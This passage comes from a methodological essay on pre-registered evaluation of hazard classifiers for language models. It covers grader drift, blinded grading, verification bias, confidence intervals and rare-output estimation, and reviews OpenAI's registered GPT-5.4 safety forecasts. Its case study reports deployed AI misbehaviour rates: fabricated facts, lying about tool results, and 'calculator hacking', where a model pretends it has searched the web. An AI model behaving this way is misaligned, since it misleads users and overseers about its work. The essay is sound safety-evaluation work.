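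They registered the rule only for Geneformer and later applied the same locked rule to the other two models. They fixed how to extract each added model's representations before testing it, but they used the same test data and don't claim a separate registration for either model. The later results are therefore weaker evidence. Likewise, if a developer adds a second classifier after testing the first, the second classifier's results are weaker evidence.

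### When another company hosts the grader

A developer can hash only the files it has. The grader is often a model on another company's servers, and sometimes the classifier is too. The developer can record such a model's name but can't save its weights. An evaluator outside the company that makes the tested model can't save that model's weights either.

Zhu and Zhang tested whether a hosted model repeated its own judgements consistently enough to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They set minimum standards of repeatability beforehand, and the model fell short in both attempts. In the first, it scored four solutions to each problem, and for some problems it scored them twice. Across 31 groups of solutions, the median correlation between the first and second rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

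The design caused much of that failure, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. The scores changed by a median of only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the four solutions were often almost tied. In 84% of problems, all four were right or all four were wrong. A grader that compares a score with a threshold has a similar weakness, because a tiny change in score can change the label of an output close to the threshold.

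In the second attempt, the model ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests again a day later, and 78 returned the same ranking, short of the standard of 99. A further 1,000 requests showed about the same agreement within a day (80.5%) as between days (80%), which was evidence against their first assumption that something had changed overnight. Across four providers, the typical agreement within a day ranged from 74% to 88%.

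A ranking of ten counts as different even if only two neighbours swap places, so these figures overstate the problem for a yes-or-no verdict. In the overnight test, the model chose the same best solution in 95 of the 100 cases, which is probably a closer guide to how often a verdict would stay the same. But if only 3% of outputs are hazardous, even a few changed verdicts in every hundred can matter a lot.

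The likely cause is that hosted services process requests from many customers in batches. The size of each batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which sometimes changes a word. Zhu and Zhang can't confirm this from outside, but they reproduced the effect on their own machine. Agreement was 98.7% when the machine was otherwise idle and 89.3% with eight other streams of requests.

The information that providers return with each answer doesn't solve the problem. Two of the four providers returned a code that identifies the system behind the answer, and the other two returned none. OpenAI's service returned 19 different codes in one day, and answers with the same code agreed slightly less often than answers with different codes. DeepSeek's code never changed, but only 88% of its rankings agreed. Automatically checking the model's name and code is still worthwhile because it can catch an announced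 replacement.

Replacing a model with a newer version can cause much larger changes. Sunkavalli had 12 models from four providers grade 2,377 student essays, and compared five pairs of older and newer models. On 977 Brazilian essays graded on a 1,000-point scale, every change of version shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only the correlation could easily have missed the differences in harshness. With a hazard grader, a shift like this would move outputs across the threshold and change the classifier's measured sensitivity, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

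Sunkavalli's study used essays rather than hazardous outputs, and all the models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock. Sunkavalli also couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that ran them. Partway through the study, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. Such a loss would affect any kind of grader, and pinning a version, which means always requesting it by its exact name, doesn't help once the provider withdraws it.

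### Keeping the measurements steady

The most dependable remedy is to run the grader and the classifier from weights stored on the developer's own machines. The developer can then hash the weights, record the software and hardware, and keep other work off the machines during the test. Repeated runs may not need to match word for word. When Xu and Chen reran a model on a different graphics processor, 58% of its outputs changed in wording, but the study's verdicts stayed the same. Using local weights may reduce accuracy, since the strongest graders are often available only as hosted services.

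If the classifier has to run on a hosted model, the developer can freeze its predictions. The developer runs the classifier on every test context before anyone runs the tested model on it, then registers a hash of the flags. The predictions in the test then stay the same even if the hosting company changes the model. The result applies to the classifier as it was on that day, so the developer still has to check that the classifier people use later gives the same flags.

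The developer can reduce random changes in a hosted grader's verdicts by requesting several verdicts on each output and taking the majority. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of differing from the grader's usual answer, the majority of five differs about 0.1% of the time. The developer must fix the number of requests beforehand. Repetition makes verdicts more consistent but not more accurate, as Sunkavalli found with essays.

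Grading the same reference items repeatedly can reveal whether the grader changed during the run. Sunkavalli had each model grade the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end. When Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable, all 12 requests failed. Silent changes are harder to notice. In a later analysis of the version changes, comparing scores on 20 repeated essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays.

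A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score, so a hazard grader needs more reference items, and many of them should be borderline. The registration above uses 200 items and allows 12 changed verdicts. If ordinary noise changes 2% of verdicts, the grader will almost never exceed that limit by chance. An unannounced update that changes 10% of verdicts will exceed it about 97% of the time, but one that changes 5% will do so only about 20% of the time. The developer should measure the ordinary noise in the rehearsal, before choosing the limit. Zhu and Zhang set both their standards without measuring the noise first, and neither turned out to be achievable. The small trial that would have shown one of them to be unrealistic cost about 3 yuan.

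The grader should also label the outputs in random order. If it labels all the flagged contexts first and then becomes harsher, the unflagged contexts will look more hazardous than they are, and the classifier will seem to have missed more hazardous outputs than it did.

The developer also has to decide in advance when to abandon the run. The decision should depend only on problems with the instruments, such as changed reference verdicts, unreadable answers or a withdrawn model, and whoever makes it shouldn't know how the classifier is doing. Otherwise the developer could abandon runs that are going badly. The report should still include abandoned runs. When Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, the study still included the model's complete Portuguese results, and Sunkavalli didn't replace it with another model for the English essays. If the developer has saved the tested model's outputs,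 a new grader can label all of them once people have checked that grader, but the developer shouldn't combine the new labels with the old grader's.

The software that enforces these rules should stop whenever it can't determine whether a condition holds. Zhu and Zhang's plan required at least two hours between batches, but the program meant to enforce this couldn't read the format of the batch names, so it let a batch start after less than 11 minutes. They abandoned that run after 618 requests, excluded its data from the analysis, and rewrote the program to reject any name it couldn't read.

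## Designing and analysing the confirmatory evaluation

Once everything is frozen, the evaluators need contexts that were not used to build the classifier. The source of those contexts limits what a good result can prove, and the grading determines whether anyone can count the hazards the classifier missed.

### Where the new contexts come from

Fresh red teaming is the cheapest way to collect many hazardous outputs. The testers should be people who contributed nothing to the exploratory data, since the original team would tend to reuse its favourite attacks. If the classifier flags 90% of the hazardous contexts that the new testers find, the developer can claim that it recognises most attacks of the kind such testers invent. As with any red teaming, the results can't show how often those attacks occur in real use. The claim also doesn't cover attackers who can practise against the classifier.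 For those, the evaluators need a separate round in which testers see every flag and try to avoid the next one.

Prompts from one tester aren't independent cases. Kaur argues that someone who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Another trial needs a different tester who carries nothing over from the first. Ten testers who each send a hundred prompts this way have therefore run ten trials, not a thousand.

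A random sample of expected use lets evaluators estimate rates, such as how many flags would be false alarms and how many hazardous outputs would get through. They can draw it from earlier conversations or, as in OpenAI's simulated deployments, from contexts that resemble real use. But thousands of such contexts may produce only a handful of hazardous outputs.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for real user queries. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 such queries. Average text similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between those prompts and the user queries. A clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper bound on the rate of harm for another kind, unless the evaluators have some reason to link the two. Kaur adds that the user queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Nobody seems to have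 published a collection of real attacks large enough to check this.

Evaluators can also combine red teaming with a sample of expected use, but they should report the two parts separately, because the pooled sensitivity depends on the ratio they chose between them. If a classifier flags 90% of the hazards from red teaming and 60% of those from ordinary use, its pooled sensitivity is 82.5% with 300 red-team hazards and 100 ordinary ones, but 67.5% with 100 red-team hazards and 300 ordinary ones.

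If people will use the classifier's flags only to direct further testing, fresh red teaming is enough. A developer who wants to call unflagged contexts safe needs a sample of expected use to estimate how many hazards the classifier misses, and red teaming to see whether attackers can make it miss more.

### Hiding the flags and grading the unflagged contexts

The evaluators should run the classifier on every context and save the scores and flags before anyone grades an output. They then run the tested model, shuffle the outputs and pass them to the graders without the flags. A person who sees the flags may grade a borderline answer as hazardous if its context was flagged, but let the same answer pass if it wasn't. Both biases raise the measured sensitivity. A model grader can be biased in the same way if a file name or a note in the prompt includes the flag.

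Medical reviewers check whether the people who read the reference test were unaware of the result of the test being evaluated. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance* of rapid tests for HIV and syphilis, for example, rated a study's risk of bias as unclear if the study didn't state that they were.

Evaluators may be tempted to skip the unflagged contexts, because nearly all of them are harmless. But if they grade only flagged contexts, they can't find any misses, and the sensitivity comes out at 100% whatever the classifier does. Grading a few unflagged contexts and pooling all the results is nearly as misleading. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer with 500 patients:

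- Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these have cancer.
- Of 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of these have cancer.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. Scaling up the 50 detected cancers in the same way gives about 67. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

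Statisticians call this scaling the Begg and Greenes method. It assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result, which may be false if doctors chose them because of other symptoms. AI evaluators can make the assumption true by choosing at random which unflagged contexts to check.

### A worked example

Suppose the evaluators draw 100,000 contexts at random from expected use, and the classifier flags 2,000 of them. The evaluators grade all the flagged contexts and a random 10,000 of the others.

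| | Contexts | Graded | Hazardous among those graded | Estimated hazardous in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 49 |
| Total | 100,000 | 12,000 | 105 | 149 |

Each graded unflagged context represents 9.8 contexts, so the five misses represent an estimated 49 misses. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 100 / 149, or 67%. Without this scaling, the estimate would wrongly be 100 / 105, or 95%.

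The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five cases. Finding 5 hazards in 10,000 contexts gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000, or 16 to 114 misses among 98,000 contexts. The sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 47% (100 / 214) to 86% (100 / 116). This calculation treats the 100 flagged hazards as fixed, which is right for a claim about these 100,000 contexts. For a claim about future contexts, the 100 is also subject to chance, but allowing for this widens the interval by only about a percentage point at each end.

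If the registered rule requires the lower limit to exceed 60%, the classifier doesn't pass, even though the estimate is above 60%. The rule is strict because a classifier that catches only half the hazards could easily have produced the same result.

The evaluators could have calculated before the test that 10,000 unflagged contexts would be too few. With 100 flagged hazards, the lower limit on sensitivity exceeds 60% only if they find at most one miss. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 69% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 67% only 4% of the time. To give the 67% classifier an even chance of passing, the evaluators would have to grade about 49,000 unflagged contexts. This calculation belongs in the plan because it can show that the developer needs to choose a lower pass mark, pay for more grading or drop the claim.

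### Choosing the interval

Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence also need to estimate sensitivity, which they call "recall". They do this by sampling both the documents a search retrieved and those it left behind. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares nine ways of calculating a confidence interval for recall. The common method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, often gave intervals that were too narrow when relevant documents were rare. For one team in a legal-search competition, it gave an upper limit of 107% for recall.

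A classifier can pass under one method of calculating the interval and fail under another. If the evaluators in the example had found two misses instead of five, the common method would give a sensitivity of 65% to 103%, and the classifier would pass. The exact method used above would put the lower limit at 59%, and the classifier would fail. The method Webber recommends, which starts from a weak assumption about the rate in each group, updates it with the sample and simulates the range of possible results, would put the lower limit at about 62%. The plan should therefore name the method and state whether the limit is one-sided. With five misses, a one-sided 95% limit is 49% instead of 47%.

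Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to take a small sample, since it may contain no misses. In the worked example, a developer who graded only 1,000 unflagged contexts would have a 61% chance of finding no misses and reporting a sensitivity of 100%. Reporting the lower limit as well would expose the problem, because it would be only about 22%. Cronin and Vickers found a published case in which researchers tested 435 people for cervical cancer, but only 122 had the definitive examination. They reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% without an interval. A single missed cancer would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

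To make the interval narrow, evaluators should grade mostly unflagged contexts. In Webber's simulations, a split of about 20% flagged and 80% unflagged came close to the best result for a range of searches, although it gave a less precise estimate of how many retrieved documents were relevant. The worked example uses a similar split of 17% and 83%.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

The calculation so far assumes that the grader is always right. If it wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless contexts as hazardous, it would add about ten false hazards to the five real ones in the unflagged sample. The 15 apparent misses would scale up to 147, and the classifier's sensitivity would seem to be about 41%, much lower than it really is.

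If the evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can work backwards. Let *t* be the true rate of hazards, *c* the share of real hazards that the grader catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The rate that the grader reports is then

*r* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, *r* is 0.15% and *f* is 0.1%. If the grader catches every real hazard, *t* is 0.05%, or five in 10,000, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model graders, with a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty in *c* and *f*.

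When hazards are rare, that uncertainty can make the correction nearly useless. Suppose the evaluators measured *f* by running the grader on 10,000 harmless contexts and found ten false alarms. The true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the low end, about ten of the 15 apparent misses are real, and the sensitivity is about 50%. At the high end, the expected false alarms outnumber the 15 apparent misses, so the formula gives a negative number of real misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. Doing so here would give a sensitivity of 100%.

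The formula also can't account for missed hazards if the grader reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the automatic grader found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When *r* is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking the denominator, *c* − *f*, before trusting a correction, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. This check is useful when hazards are common but isn't enough when they are rare. In the example, the denominator is 0.999, almost the best possible, but the correction fails because the false alarms outnumber the real hazards.

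Fiedler also warns against borrowing a grader's error rates from tests on a different model. On biology questions, the denominator for one grader was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. Evaluators should therefore measure the grader's errors on outputs from the model they are testing.

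Human review of every positive verdict is a better remedy for false alarms. In the example, the grader would report about 15 hazards among the unflagged contexts and 102 among the flagged ones. People would have to review 117 of the 12,000 contexts, and if they are reliable, the false-positive rate would no longer matter. They should review the positives from both groups without seeing the flags. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if patients with a positive test get a better reference test than the others, both sensitivity and specificity are overestimated.

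Human review of the grader's positives doesn't reveal the hazards that the grader missed. If the grader misses the same share of flagged and unflagged hazards, the estimated sensitivity hardly changes, because both counts shrink in proportion. But if the grader tends to miss the same hazards as the classifier, the estimate will be too high. For example, if the grader catches every flagged hazard but only half of the unflagged ones, the five misses should be ten, and the true sensitivity is 51% instead of 67%. The evaluators can reduce this risk by setting the grader's threshold low, so that people review more borderline contexts. At a false-positive rate of 2%, people would have to review about 240 harmless contexts as well as the hazardous ones, which is still a small part of the total. The locked plan has to include the low threshold.

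### How prevalence changes the value of a flag

The classifier in the example has a specificity of 98%, and the contexts it flags are 100 times as likely to be hazardous as those it doesn't. But its positive predictive value is only 5%, because 1,900 of its 2,000 flags are false alarms.

A test set with an artificial balance hides this. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% performs as follows on two sets of 100,000 contexts:

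| Share of contexts that are hazardous | Hazards flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 0.15% | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |

A developer who tested the classifier on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless contexts could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were right, even though about 97% would be wrong in use, where hazards are much rarer. The evaluators should therefore estimate the predictive value (the share of flags that are right) on a sample that reflects expected use, or report it for several plausible rates of hazard.

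Recalculating assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. Sensitivity can fall if it was measured on red-team attacks, which are often long and strange and therefore easier to separate from ordinary traffic than a dangerous question in plain language. Specificity can also fall, because a classifier that rarely flags homework questions may flag many more harmless contexts in a hospital, where people often ask about overdoses.

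### How many contexts a clean result needs

A developer who hopes to find no misses can work out the sample size from the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no hazards in *n* independent contexts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

If graders find no misses in *n* unflagged contexts, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate of misses is below 3/*n*. If the graders in the example had found none in 10,000 unflagged contexts, the rate would be below 0.03%. That allows up to 29 misses among 98,000 contexts, so the sensitivity would be at least 77%. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the evaluators could allow only 11 misses among the 98,000, and they would need about 26,000 graded contexts with no misses. Even one miss would fail this test, and a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass only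 about one time in five.

Kaur's formula from the first section instead measures how far a clean result should shift belief from one rate of harm towards half that rate. At a rate of 1%, shifting the odds by a factor of 2 requires 138 clean prompts, a factor of 10 requires 458 and a factor of 100 requires 915. For *p* = 0.01, the logarithm of the fraction in the formula, (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2), is −0.005038, and dividing the logarithms of 2, 10 and 100 by 0.005038 and rounding up gives these sample sizes. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% when the true rate is 1%. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may benefit if AI developers buy more testing, but the algebra is elementary and all four figures are correct.

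Kaur writes that with 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate of 0.5%, although her wording suggests that they point in opposite directions. The evaluators would expect about five hazardous outputs at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. A clean result shifts the odds towards that rate by a factor of about 14, and a single failure by a factor of about 7. Kaur acknowledges later in the paper that the evidence from a single failure can change direction.

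The formula also gives a way to choose how strong the evidence should be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the evidence should shift the odds by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 9,204 at a rate of 0.1%.

The strength of a clean red-teaming result depends on what the same testers would have achieved against an unsafe model. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards the acceptable model, about as much as 437 clean prompts at a rate of 1%. If it would instead succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the testers' success on a reference model known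 to produce the harm. She notes that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

All these sample sizes assume independent contexts. If the sample contains groups of *m* similar contexts, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten contexts from each user and a within-user correlation of 0.1, a sample of 10,000 contexts gives about as much precision as 5,300 independent ones. The simplest solution is to draw one context per user. If that isn't possible, the evaluators can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole users, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers.

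### Sampling where misses are likely

Evaluators can estimate the number of misses more precisely, with the same amount of grading, by grouping the unflagged contexts by the classifier's saved scores and sampling each group separately. Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged contexts score just below the cut-off and contain 40 of the 49 misses, while the other 90,000 contain nine. A simple random sample of 10,000 estimates the total number of misses with a standard error of about 21. If the evaluators instead grade 4,000 contexts from the high-scoring group and 6,000 from the rest, and scale up the misses found in each group separately, the standard error falls to about 13.

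This stratified sampling improves the estimate more than it improves the guarantee. The 6,000 contexts sampled from the low-scoring group would probably contain one miss or none. Even if they contained none, by the rule of three the whole group could still contain up to 45. These misses are the most worrying because the classifier confidently gave them low scores, so evaluators shouldn't leave the group out to save money. They also have to fix the groups and how many contexts to sample from each before grading starts, or they could keep sampling wherever misses seem scarce.

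### Estimating very rare outputs

Some hazards are too rare to find by running each context ten times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. A context that looks harmless in a test can therefore produce many hazardous outputs if enough people use it.

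An earlier study by Anthropic researchers and others had tried to forecast such failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will include worse ones. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score:

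score = −log(−log *p*)

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" gives each request a score of −log(−log p), where p is the probability that the request produces a hazardous output. It found that the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. The paper fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the line predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

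In tests with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, so it doesn't allow for attackers who change their approach. To save computing time, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can express the same information in many ways.

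Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful reply more cheaply, using a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal state to create an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply in the original model / probability of the reply in the unsafe version

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of samples. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely in the original model, so each has a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then 100 × (1 / 2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Simple sampling would need about 10,000 replies to find one harmful reply. On their test requests, the researchers matched the results of simple sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

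The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on a commercial model. It is also sensitive to false alarms from the grader. A refusal is typical of the original model, so its weight in the estimate may be 1 or more. If the grader wrongly labels one such refusal among 500 replies as harmful, that mistake adds at least 0.2% to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate in the example. People should therefore review the harmful verdicts with the largest weights first.

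An accurate probability of a hazardous output for one wording of a request may also be a poor predictor of the probability for another wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to make the rephrased requests adversarial. For Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a rephrased version. A test of rare hazards should therefore include several wordings of each request, and evaluators must treat those wordings as one group when they calculate the effective sample size.

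Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of extreme replies using only the model's replies. They generate prompts from random numbers, keep those with the most extreme replies, and search near them for prompts with even more extreme replies. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second and 10% of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third is one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they measured very long and repetitive replies, not hazardous ones, and their artificial prompts don't represent real use. They say the probabilities are useful for comparing models but shouldn't be read as rates in deployment.

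None of these forecasting methods is reliable enough to decide whether a classifier passes, since a tenfold error in the forecast could easily reverse the verdict. Developers can best use them to look for danger among the unflagged contexts after the registered count is complete. If the worst unflagged context in a month of use is forecast to produce hazardous outputs often, the developer should hesitate to call the unflagged contexts safe, even if the classifier has passed.

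### Reporting a pass, a failure or an inconclusive result

A rule based only on the lower limit separates classifiers that pass from those that don't. It doesn't distinguish a bad classifier from a small sample. The report can do so by also comparing the upper limit with the pass mark. In the worked example, with 100 flagged hazards and a mark of 60%, the possible results are:

| Misses found in 10,000 unflagged contexts | Example | Result |
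|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 miss: sensitivity 91%, interval 65% to almost 100% | Pass |
| 2 to 12 | 5 misses: sensitivity 67%, interval 47% to 86% | Inconclusive |
| 13 or more | 20 misses: sensitivity 34%, interval 25% to 46% | Failure |

Whatever the result, readers need the full table of counts, the interval, the source of the contexts and the number of cases the evaluators excluded. Medical researchers often leave out such details. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 studies of diagnostic tests in the journal *European Radiology*. Fewer than 20% included the two-by-two table, explained the sample size or described what happened to unclear results, and only one gave a registration number. Requiring researchers to report such details seems to help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found that the share of studies in *Radiology*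 that stated how they selected patients (such as at random or for convenience) rose from 56% in 2015 to 93% in 2019, after the journal made a reporting checklist compulsory.

The report also has to state what was counted. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were judged this way. A report on a context classifier should give both the number of hazardous contexts and the number of hazardous outputs.

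If the classifier passes, the developer can claim only what the plan set out to test. In the example, the claim would be that on contexts drawn at random from expected use, classifier 1.0 flags more than 60% of those in which Model M produces a hazardous output. The report should add that 95% of the flags were false alarms, because a reader who sees only the sensitivity might expect most flags to be right. It shouldn't conclude from the pass that unflagged contexts are safe, unless the plan also set a limit on the rate of hazards among them.

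If the classifier fails the evaluation, the developer should publish the result and may revise the classifier. The test contexts then become exploratory data, useful because the missed hazards show where the classifier is weak. The next version needs a new plan and new test contexts.

Evaluators are most tempted to continue testing when the result is inconclusive. They can add another 10,000 contexts, for example, only if the plan allowed for a second stage and set stricter limits to account for it. Drug trials offer a safer way to correct a sample that is too small. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a check partway through a trial in which researchers estimate how many patients they need without learning who received which treatment. AI evaluators could similarly count all the hazardous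 contexts so far, without seeing which ones the classifier had flagged, and enlarge the sample if the total is lower than they expected.

If the plan allowed neither, the result stays inconclusive. The developer can't use it to support restrictions or promises of safety that depend on a sensitivity above 60%. But 5% of the flagged contexts in the example were hazardous, compared with 0.05% of the others, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Testers could reasonably use the flags to decide where to look next while the developer prepares a larger evaluation.

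## A documented case: OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

The closest published example of this process is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI's researchers fixed a set of output graders, registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave, and compared them with what the graders found in real ChatGPT conversations. They didn't build a context classifier, and their forecasts give the rate of each kind of misbehaviour but don't predict which conversations will produce it. OpenAI also ran the study on its own model, with its own graders and with user data that outsiders can't inspect. But the researchers published the results of every version of their forecasts, including those that made their method look worse, so readers can see how much each change mattered.

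### How the simulation works

The method replays old conversations with the new model:

1. The researchers sampled user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model, and kept each conversation up to that message. Their GPT-5.2 data covered about 200,000 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't yet on the researchers' list.
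4. The researchers froze a grader for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast.
5. After the release, they ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from days 7 to 21.

The list had 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The graders were written instructions for GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, which judged only the last reply in each conversation.

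Using the same graders before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all extremist replies both times, the forecast can match the observed rate while the true rate is twice as high. A grader that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless replies would add about 10 cases per 100,000, which is close to several of the observed rates. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that they may be imperfect.

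### The hypotheses and the scoring rule

The researchers registered three hypotheses:

1. The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.
2. The simulation forecasts rates better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, a set of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has such prompts for nine of the disallowed-content categories.
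3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

To test the first two, they scored each forecast with a formula called the binomial negative log-likelihood:

score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies graded, and *K* is the number the grader flagged. A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising, and over many samples the true rate gets the lowest score.

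The table shows results for seven categories. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Observed | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | none |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | none |
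| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | none |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast scores 0.00388 and GPT-5.2's rate scores 0.00332, so assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been better. For lying about tools, the simulation correctly forecast that the rate would triple.

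The formula gives common misbehaviour far more weight than rare misbehaviour. The simulation's bad forecast for fabricated facts hurt its score about 73 times as much as its better forecast for extremism helped. The researchers write that they care more about whether a forecast is wrong by a large factor, but found that hard to use in a statistical test. A developer who registers a single score for a context classifier across many hazards faces the same choice of measure, and could pass mainly by doing well on the most common hazard.

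### What changed between March and the final results

The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The April revision left the categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests unchanged. The measurement period had ended more than three weeks before 21 April, so the evidence that nobody looked at the outcomes before that date is the team's own account.

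The paper places the first registration before GPT-5.4's release, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling the model out on Thursday 5 March. The measurement period, 12 to 26 March, also fits a release on the 5th. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, which hardly affects the result because the first forecasts still came before any of the conversations used to check them.

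After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the registered figures. One was in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and correcting it made those estimates compare better with the simulation's. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the mistake made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was, which favoured the simulation.

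| Version of the forecasts | Compared with GPT-5.2's rates | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
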